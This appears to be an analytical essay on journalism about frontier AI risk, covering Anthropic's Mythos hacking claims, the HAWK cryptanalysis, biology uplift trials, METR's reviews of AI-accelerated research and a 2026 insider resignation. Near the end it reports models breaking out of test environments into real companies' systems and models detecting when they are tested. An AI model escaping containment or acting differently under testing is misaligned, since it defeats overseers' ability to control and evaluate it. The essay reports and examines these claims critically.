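Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley and contributes to *The Atlantic*, thinks too few technology reporters live near the companies. "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco," she said. She also wants reporters to accept that founders and engineers mean what they say. Her example was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted that half of white-collar jobs would disappear by 2030. She thinks he believes this and isn't making it up to sell a product, though he could still be wrong.

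Ed Zitron, an independent writer and podcaster who also works in public relations, disagrees. He said the companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you" and that the best reporting gets past the marketing. He also said he begins every story prepared to be wrong and is most sceptical of what he wants to be true.

Much of this disagreement is about sincerity, which doesn't settle whether the claim is true. If Sun is right about Amodei, a reporter can stop wondering whether Amodei is lying but still has to find out what his forecast is based on. If Zitron is right about the incentives, a reporter has a good reason to look for outside evidence. The British scares give some support to both, since distrust served reporters well on mad cow disease and badly on MMR.

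Where reporters live affects their sourcing. Reporters in San Francisco can meet company researchers and hear things that never appear in a press release, but the people they meet may all share the same assumptions about how powerful the next model will be. Metz, who lives there, told The Objective that reporters should travel to Toronto, Europe and China because people in other places see the technology differently. Reporters covering frontier risk can use such trips to meet experts who do not share the confidence common in San Francisco, and then ask both groups for their evidence.

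Radhika Rajkumar, an editor at the technology site ZDNet, put more weight on learning how the products work. Without that knowledge, she said, a reporter has nothing to check a marketing executive's claims against. Sun agreed, and said she had met technology reporters who had never used ChatGPT and whose descriptions were out of date as a result. This advice helps with claims about a publicly available chatbot, but is much less useful for claims about an unreleased model or a test involving dangerous pathogens, which a reporter could not responsibly repeat.

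Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, told The Objective that his thoughts were not settled enough for an interview.

The speakers at the Reuters Institute's conference in March were more worried about reporters who avoid covering AI. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism said that jargon puts off non-specialists and serves the companies. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center said that stories that make AI seem frightening and complicated discourage people from asking how it works. Rathi said that much AI coverage cites no experts at all, which he called "a real red flag". He recommended an arrangement his own newsroom had found useful for covering climate, in which specialists write their own stories and also work with other desks.

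McIntyre also suggests talking to the industry's lowest-paid workers, such as data labelers and content moderators, as she does, because other reporters forget them and they may be more willing to talk than better-paid staff. These workers can describe how companies build and police their systems. They are less likely to have seen the tests for dangerous capabilities, so reporters on frontier risk would still need other sources.

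Kao's and McIntyre's complaints closely match those of the Pulitzer Center's 12 experts, but both have ties to the Center, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be from people with no connection to it. The Center's event notice, *The AI Stories We Tell—and the Ones We Don’t* (2026), lists Kao as its senior AI editor and McIntyre as a former fellow of its AI programme.

### Coverage after September 2026

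Many general newsrooms had to cover frontier risk in a hurry when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at NPR, described the effect on his team a month later. The team had covered AI for years, and he had previously edited stories about disinformation. After the resignation, listeners and the network's news programmes showed more interest, and NPR sped up its coverage. Neely did not think the method changed, but his team returned to basic questions. The following week, he edited a conversation about why people fear for humanity, which tried to separate exaggeration from real grounds for concern.

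Huo Jingnan, a reporter on his team, also interviewed the outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to bring in before releases. They told her that they got too little time. The researchers she spoke to also said that test results predict a model's behaviour poorly, because nobody can foresee every way that people will use it. Reporters can do this kind of story without access to a model. It gives listeners reason to be cautious about the next set of test results, whether alarming or reassuring.

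Neely has chosen not to follow Sun's advice very far. He occasionally tries chatbots but does not write or edit with them, because NPR promises news made by humans. He conceded that he is less of a "power user" than some people. When asked whether his team ever looked like the "doomer desk", he said that disruption from AI was already visible while its benefits were still partly theoretical. Researchers who use AI in medicine or mathematics would dispute that, and his answer shows how an editor's view of the technology can affect the balance of coverage.

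Other outlets have reporters who cover little besides AI. On 1 December, Rocket Drew of The Information, a technology news site, and Jared Perlo of NBC News discussed how journalists cover frontier AI, what gets in their way and which stories deserve more attention on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Drew, 2026). Lawfare introduced them as reporters with years on the beat and many scoops, whose work helps lawmakers and regulators keep track of the field. If that is right, a small group of specialists matters far beyond its own readers, because general reporters repeat their stories and officials who cannot see inside the companies depend on them.

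### Training reporters

Newsrooms and charities have started to teach reporters about AI, though many of the lessons are about using it. *The Guardian* has made training mandatory. Chris Moran told the Reuters Institute's conference that the training explains how the models work, how often they rely on poor sources and why journalists should distrust their output. A reporter who has learned this is better placed to question a company's claims, though the course has another purpose. Several of Kuai's Chinese interviewees also had seminars at work, mostly about trying out the tools.

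Other programs train reporters to cover AI. The Pulitzer Center runs the AI Spotlight Series, which it created with the journalist Karen Hao, and a network of fellows who investigate AI. Eckert planned a workshop for the European Science-Media Hub's 2026 summer school, with exercises in judging claims by companies and researchers. She is also connecting technology journalists at different German outlets so they can share what they know, which helps those with no colleague in their newsroom to ask.

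These courses reflect their organisers' priorities. Eckert wants more attention to the concentration of power in a few companies, and the Pulitzer Center's programme focuses on accountability for harm. The experts Fermiano and Goerg interviewed suggested that reporters look for sources in sociology, anthropology and environmental science, and among advocacy groups and academics without company ties. Those sources would improve a story about surveillance or working conditions. To check a claim about biological weapons, a reporter would need a virologist and a specialist in testing AI models, but the organisers describe no training in finding either.

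## Who could check the claim: hacking, cryptography, biology and faster AI research

Training can teach a reporter what to ask about a technical claim, but someone also has to be able to test the answer. Some of the claims AI companies made in 2026 were much easier for outsiders to test than others. One came with code that anyone with a large enough computer could run, while another rested on company data that only one outside group had seen. If first accounts last because nobody can contradict them, we should expect developers to have the most influence on coverage of claims that are hardest for outsiders to test.

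### Hacking: a model that only selected partners could use

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skills it believed "could reshape cybersecurity". Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It did not release the model to the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

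Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's owner has fixed it, so Anthropic had a good reason not to publish the full list. Without the list, reporters could not check the large total for themselves.

Three early accounts presented Anthropic's claim as fact, with little scrutiny and no new evidence. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* (2026) largely reproduced the announcement, including the line that the model finds flaws "better than all but the most skilled humans". In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, published in *Forbes* on 8 April, Carvão (2026) attributed the claim of thousands of flaws to the company but called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in his own voice. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,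 dropped the attribution and said the model had "autonomously identified and exploited" unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the model's risks. Outsiders had not yet settled how good the model was.

Commentators without access to the model could only judge how plausible the claim was. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the claim seemed overhyped and objected that Anthropic was describing a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself".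 The sceptic accepted some of the results but wanted to know how Anthropic had obtained them and how much humans had helped. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered critics who thought his explainer video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had been too alarmist. He thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. Tom Quinn, reporting the same tests for the technology site Digit, wrote that the "jury is still out", because the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The two accounts are compatible, because the institute was comparing the model with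 earlier models and Quinn was asking how much damage it could do. A reader who saw only one account would have been more worried or less worried than the tests justified.

### What Epoch's review could and could not settle

On 11 June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the most thorough outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review separates two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic's announcement had praised together. Discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness to make a program do something its owner forbids.

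Epoch combined about 15 tests of exploit development into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Epoch also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Other tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

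Discovery was much harder to judge, because no public test of it was difficult enough to separate the best models. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but more searching could also explain it, because the company had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. A security team that spent 3.6 times as much on searching, and found flaws at the same rate per dollar as before, would produce the May increase without a better model.

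The best test of that explanation came from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and new flaws were unusually hard to find there. Epoch concluded that the practical gain in discovery was unclear. It thought the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

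Epoch compiled scores that Anthropic, the British institute, test designers and companies with access had published, and did not run the model itself. One of the tests behind the model's high index was Anthropic's own. Partners that Anthropic had chosen, such as Mozilla and Amazon's cloud division, also gave favourable reports. Still, the index drew on enough independent tests that the jump in exploit development is hard to dismiss.

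Epoch's review appeared 65 days after the announcement and two days after Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5. Epoch expected its conclusions to hold for the new model, which was only modestly better at hacking. Most outlets had covered the original claim in April, when nobody could yet have reported what Epoch's evidence supports.

### Cryptography: an attack that outsiders could run

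A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or a website is authentic. HAWK was a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had advanced it to the third round of a competition for new standards, but nobody had deployed it. On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

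HAWK starts from a highly regular grid of points, called a lattice, in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the same grid as though from a different angle, and an attacker has to work out how the two views correspond. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a hidden symmetry in the grid would make this much easier, but not that HAWK's grid had one an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by two Anthropic researchers (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), showed that an attacker could then recover the key by repeatedly finding the shortest line between points in a smaller grid, which has 257 dimensions for HAWK-512.

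Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is easy to misunderstand. It means that the designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the old level of security. The estimated work of an attack on HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many for anyone to carry out. In *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), the security firm Qtonic Quantum reported those figures correctly but also wrote that the attack "cuts roughly in half the work needed". Halving the work would have reduced it only to 2¹⁴⁹, a negligible change. The estimated reduction is a factor of 2⁴², or more than four trillion.

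Outsiders could check the attack because Anthropic released working code. The code targets HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers had published for people to practise on. It takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server to turn a public key into one that can sign messages, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). It then signs a message and checks the signature with NIST's reference software, so people can see whether the signature passes without trusting Anthropic or following the mathematics. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that you can send people the code and let them check.

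According to Qtonic Quantum's account of the competition's mailing list, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn. The check took longer than the public timeline suggests, because Anthropic had sent the attack to the designers in June, which gave them weeks to study it before the announcement.

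Outsiders had also tested an earlier claim about HAWK, with the opposite result. On 25 June four researchers published an argument that an attacker could recover HAWK's keys quickly if four unproved assumptions held. They said they had not tested the assumptions and did not claim to have broken the scheme. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026) describes spending about two days implementing the method with help from Claude and GPT models. The attack could be quick only if a certain quantity grew slowly with the size of the scheme, but that quantity rose about 360-fold when he doubled the size. He published his rebuttal on 5 July, and one of the four researchers later acknowledged the error.

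### What the early HAWK stories got right and wrong

The Hacker News described the earlier research and the limits of the code, and noted that nobody yet knew how NIST or the designers would respond. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), a short summary of that story published on 29 July, reported that HAWK remained a candidate. The designers withdrew HAWK the same day. Samaa TV's later story, *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*, reported the withdrawal and cited two outside experts, Green and Google's Sophie Schmieg, who said that "HAWK is dead".

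The outside check settled whether the attack worked, but people still disagreed about what it showed. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* said in its headline that "years of expert review missed" the flaws. HAWK's designers gave a different account. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. According to Qtonic Quantum, another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to draft a weaker attack 11 days before Anthropic's announcement.

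Ducas and van Gent have reasons to stress their own field's progress, just as Anthropic has reasons to stress its model's. Green, who had no part in either side's work, agreed that the attack used well-known tools. He considered that a warning in itself, because AI can cheaply do thorough searches with known tools.

Running the code cannot show how much of the work the model did, so readers mostly have to take Anthropic's word for it. The company said that its researcher was not an expert in lattices and gave only occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project. How much the model did on its own matters more to frontier risk than HAWK does, because a model that needs an expert's help threatens far fewer systems than one that doesn't.

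### The same announcement, without a working test

On the same day, Anthropic also announced that Mythos Preview had sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) by 200 to 800 times. AES protects much of the world's data. The attack works only on a form that scrambles data in seven rounds, while the full version that Anthropic studied uses ten.

No one can run this attack, so someone has to check the reasoning on paper. Green says it would take 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages the attacker chose. Anthropic says the model took about a week to find the method, and two of its researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green doubted whether the improvement would turn out to be real once someone worked out every detail.

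He nevertheless explained within a day how limited the claim was. Cryptographers have long measured attacks by the number of rounds, operations and messages they need, and Anthropic had published all of these figures. Anyone who knew the field could see from them that the attack threatened nobody, even if the proof was correct. The Next Web's headline gave the two results equal prominence, although Green considered the AES attack much less interesting than the other.

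Similar questions arose in November, when Anthropic used unreleased models to find a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards. This attack is also theoretical. Greg Otto reported in CyberScoop that it weakened the mathematics only slightly and that reviewers considered current data safe (*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). Specialist reporters can get such answers quickly when a claim comes with figures that other specialists can interpret.

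### Biology: results that developers cannot safely publish in full

Claims about biological weapons cannot be traced to a single announcement. When developers say that a new model is near the level at which their safety policies call for stronger protection, or that they cannot rule out that it has reached that level, they publish the conclusion but withhold much of the evidence. They have good reason to do so, because a detailed account of what the model got right could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

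Reporters therefore can't ask an outside expert to check the claim, as they could with HAWK. An independent virologist can comment on whether the danger is plausible, but can't tell from the published verdict how hard the questions were or how good the answers were.

Outsiders can instead measure whether AI helps people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The whole set was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five). Chance easily explains a difference that small.

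This trial is better evidence about practical skill than a written test, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It does not settle the question for the models of late 2026, partly because it was small. Each group had about 76 people and very few in either finished, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. If the small advantage was real, better models could widen it.

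Developers had already replaced the mid-2025 models with stronger ones when the results appeared in February 2026, and have done so again since. The trial also tested only beginners, so it doesn't show how much a model might help someone with laboratory training.

A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a danger is also hard to refute, because it describes the limits of the developer's own tests. An outsider can overturn it only by ruling the danger out, and a trial that finds no significant effect but has wide uncertainty does not do that. Reporters could truthfully write "AI may help novices make weapons" and "AI gave novices no significant help" in the same week, because the two headlines would concern different models and rest on different standards of proof.

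Researchers could narrow the gap by repeating the trial with each new generation of models. They could publish the success rates without the methods, which would show readers whether the danger was growing without helping anyone carry out an attack. Such trials need a laboratory and many volunteers, so their results will always come later than a system card.

### Faster AI research: a verdict without most of its evidence

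Whether AI is speeding up its own development is the hardest of these claims for outsiders to test, because most of the evidence is in a company's internal records. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected especially to a staff survey because of its small sample and wording, and because earlier METR research had found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

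In August, the public version of Anthropic's next report described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two, and that the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company had also written privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was literally true of that figure, but reporters with only the public version could not have known how close to two it was.

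METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, during which its staff interviewed employees and saw data about unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered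 most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, since a detailed explanation of what speeds up AI research would help competitors speed up theirs, but it is also commercially convenient. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged both motives and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his statement in full and reported that details of the technology and its risks had come mainly from AI companies.

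Some of METR's caution disappeared in the coverage. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the measured speed-up was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, but summarized this as the pace having doubled. It also listed "No bottlenecks" as a takeaway, when METR had written that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that readers can't tell how hard METR looked, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

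The Indian Express also reported that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR criticized such surveys in May, which is a reason to distrust the figure. Even if it were accurate, it would be consistent with an overall speed-up of 1.9. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast.

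Outsiders can check a little of this from the test scores of models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at the released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much easier to see, but outsiders can't test them.

METR's judgement still carries weight without the redacted evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its prior beliefs, and its judgement contradicted the impression Anthropic's public report had given. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

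### Does the developer's account win when outsiders cannot test?

| Claim | Evidence open to the public | Who could test it | Time to an outside answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking skill | Company statements, test scores, later records of flaws | Partners and the British institute | About nine weeks for a full review |
| An attack greatly weakens HAWK | Paper and working code | Anyone with a large server | About five hours in public, after weeks of private review |
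| A faster attack on weakened AES | Paper and the model's reasoning | Nobody by running it; experts by reading | One day to judge its importance, longer to judge whether it is correct |
| New models may help novices make biological weapons | The developers' verdicts, few details | Testers whom developers admit; trials of released models | None yet for current models |
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | METR's conclusions, little of the evidence behind them | METR | About three months after the August report |

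HAWK and biology fit the expected pattern well. Outsiders could test the HAWK attack, so within days HAWK's designers and independent cryptographers were publicly disputing Anthropic's account of its importance. In biology, nobody outside the developers has equivalent evidence about current models, so their verdicts stand.

The hacking claim also fits, and it shows how a first account can persist after people begin to doubt it. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a leap, and for two months critics mostly argued over whether it was one. In Hall and colleagues' terms, the first speaker had defined the dispute. Epoch's most useful contribution was to replace the question of whether it was a leap with two others, which had different answers.

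The AES attack does not fit this pattern well. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have verified it in a day, but the company's account did not prevail among experts, because Green could judge the attack's importance from published numbers. Developers seldom state their claims about biology and loss of control in units that outsiders already use. Agreed units of measurement could therefore reduce a developer's control over the story, even when the test itself must stay secret.

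The METR case fits only partly. The public can check almost nothing in it, but reporters used METR's figure, which was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own August wording. One outside group with access was enough to displace the developer's account. However, Anthropic decided to give METR access and controlled what readers could see of its evidence, and the terms on which evaluators may publish are in dispute.

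These cases do not establish that openness weakened the developer's account. Companies choose what to release, and they may publish code mainly when they are confident it will work. Anthropic described its HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found. If companies tend to publish weak claims without the means to test them, checkable claims will look reliable partly because of that choice. An outside check plainly refuted only one claim here, the four academics' suggestion that HAWK might fall quickly. Saarinen could refute it because they had published every assumption.

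## Warnings from insiders: the 2023 extinction statement and the 2026 Anthropic resignation

Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction the way Saarinen tested the suggested attack on HAWK, so when AI insiders make one, reporters can check only who is speaking, what that person has seen and what they might gain. Reporters had to do this on a large scale in May 2023 and again in September 2026.

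### Twenty-two words in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

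The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. The Center kept it short to help people voice a worry they found hard to raise and to show how many others shared it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concern only in private. A longer text would probably have lost signatories, because people who agree about the danger have different views on what to do.

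Reporters could check little about the 2023 statement except who had signed it, so their coverage focused on the signatories. Hall and colleagues had described how accredited sources supply the first interpretation of an event, but here the sources offered an interpretation when no event had occurred.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the coverage. CNN's media newsletter found it too muted for a warning about human extinction, while AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies and campaigns on automated decision-making, called extinction talk an industry strategy. Who was right depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is one in ten, almost no amount of coverage is too much, but if it is negligible, the stories gave the companies free publicity. The signatories gave no probability, so editors had no basis for judging.

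Altman's earlier writing weakens the charge that the statement was strategic. He wrote in a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he did not invent the fear to sell ChatGPT. But the belief could still be useful to OpenAI. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked a US Senate panel to require licences for the most powerful models, a rule that large developers could afford more easily than small ones.

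### A resignation, hour by hour

By the summer of 2026 company leaders were issuing longer, more specific versions of the warning. In July several of them signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that society might need the option of gaining time to deal with AI's risks. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta among the signatories. By September more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, including Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code.

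| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
| 6 September | Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for a coordinated slowdown |
| 8 September, 7:46 p.m. | The *Wall Street Journal* reportedly posts an exclusive on Coxon's resignation |
| 8 September, 8:04 p.m. | Coxon announces it himself in seven posts on X |
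| 8 September, 9:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses the warning |
| 9 September, morning | Sanders cites Coxon in support of his bill, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois follows 42 minutes later |
| 9 September | Coxon speaks to Axios and Fox News |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes a proposal for slowing and regulating development, and the investor David Sacks questions the resignation on the podcast All-In |
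| 24 September | Pirate Wires reports that a communications firm worked with Coxon |

Most of the clock times come from Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a commentary that takes Sacks's side. It argues for planning partly on the basis of the 18 minutes between the *Journal*'s story and the thread. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* points out that nobody can verify that gap, because the newspaper has since updated the page.

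The story itself, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in full, is better evidence than the timestamps because it includes an interview. Coxon told the *Journal* it was "kind of insane" that such work happened on engineers' MacBooks in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project. He must have arranged to talk to the reporter, most likely before he posted, just as companies arrange exclusives for product launches. This shows that he planned his announcement, which is a reason to doubt any account of him speaking out on impulse.

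Early reports also contained small errors. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". That figure was a count of views, and X can count the same person several times. The article also said Sanders would soon introduce his bill, which makes the bill look like a response to Coxon, but Sanders and Casar had announced it five days before the thread.

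### What Coxon and Hubinger disclosed

Coxon's main claim was that AI's builders sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private that they toned down for the press. Two people still working at Anthropic backed him that night, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Their support makes the claim about insiders' beliefs the best supported part of the warning. Three people's accounts still can't show how common the belief is among all the staff of two companies, but an anonymous survey could.

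Hubinger then went beyond Coxon's disclosures, saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and Hubinger leads that work. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that this was not a leak or a disgruntled exit, because the person describing the state of the work was responsible for it.

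In his other sentence, which made the better headline, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He gave no method, and no method could make such a figure a measurement, because there are no past AI extinctions to count. The figure is his own expert judgement, and two equally informed colleagues could give estimates that differ tenfold.

The figure also changed as people repeated it. Coxon's "end of the decade" is a little over four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" covers ten years. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) gave Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk is unevenly spread, but he did not give the shorter timeframe attributed to him.

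Coxon's other statements were mostly predictions. He told the *Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything. He based these predictions on the speed of progress and competitive pressure, and offered no internal results.

He alleged no misconduct at Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals. When WIRED asked whether it was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports from the same interview that he considered Anthropic by far the most responsible of the companies. So when he opened by charging that neither company was acting responsibly, he was criticising them for taking part in the race. He expected competition to make companies skip steps in overseeing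 their models, and thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown.

### The missing documents

On 10 September Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had shared no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring a danger. The magazine quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". Amuse on X similarly complained that the press had treated a forecast as a disclosure, which "did the work a leaked file would have done". Karl Bode, a long-standing critic of technology coverage, went further in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), writing that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" and that the press had joined in a work of fiction.

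The complaint is fair about the forecast but weaker about Coxon, who alleged no wrongdoing and so had none to document. Much of the expectation came from the word "whistleblower", which Axios put in its headline on 9 September and which both critics and supporters used. Coxon rejects the label. In the *Journal*'s later profile, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he was only making public what AI researchers discuss in private.

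Bode also attributes to Coxon the belief that software has become sentient, but that belief does not appear in the posts and interviews that reporters quoted. The closest remark is Coxon's comment to Axios that models know when people are testing them and that this is now a daily fact of working with them, but a model can detect a test without being conscious.

Marks did point to evidence that outsiders could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that he cited models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Hugging Face has published its own record of one such break-in. These break-ins support the claim that developers cannot fully control their models today. The claim that AI could cause extinction requires further assumptions about how capable the models will become and whether anyone could stop them.

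Axios' editors openly told readers that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but published them because members of Congress needed to know what AI's creators believed. They added that insiders see unreleased models, so "it seems reckless not to take them seriously". The editors were applying Becker's hierarchy of credibility and explaining why. Their reasons are respectable, since passing on an uncheckable warning with a caveat is better than suppressing or endorsing it. However, readers who saw only the headline missed the caveat.

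### Four months

Critics also said that Coxon had hardly worked at Anthropic. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) says he was there for less than two months. Coxon told Axios that he worked there for four months and left two months before his stock would have vested, which happens after six months. His figure is the better one because he tied it to a company rule that hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted, and because RedState, a conservative site hostile to his campaign, also gives roughly four months. Before Anthropic, he worked at OpenAI for more than two years, starting in 2023.

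Four months is too short to judge how a company behaves over time, so his praise of Anthropic's safety work deserves as much caution as a complaint would. His short tenure matters less for his claim about what researchers believe, because he based it on both companies and more senior people confirmed it.

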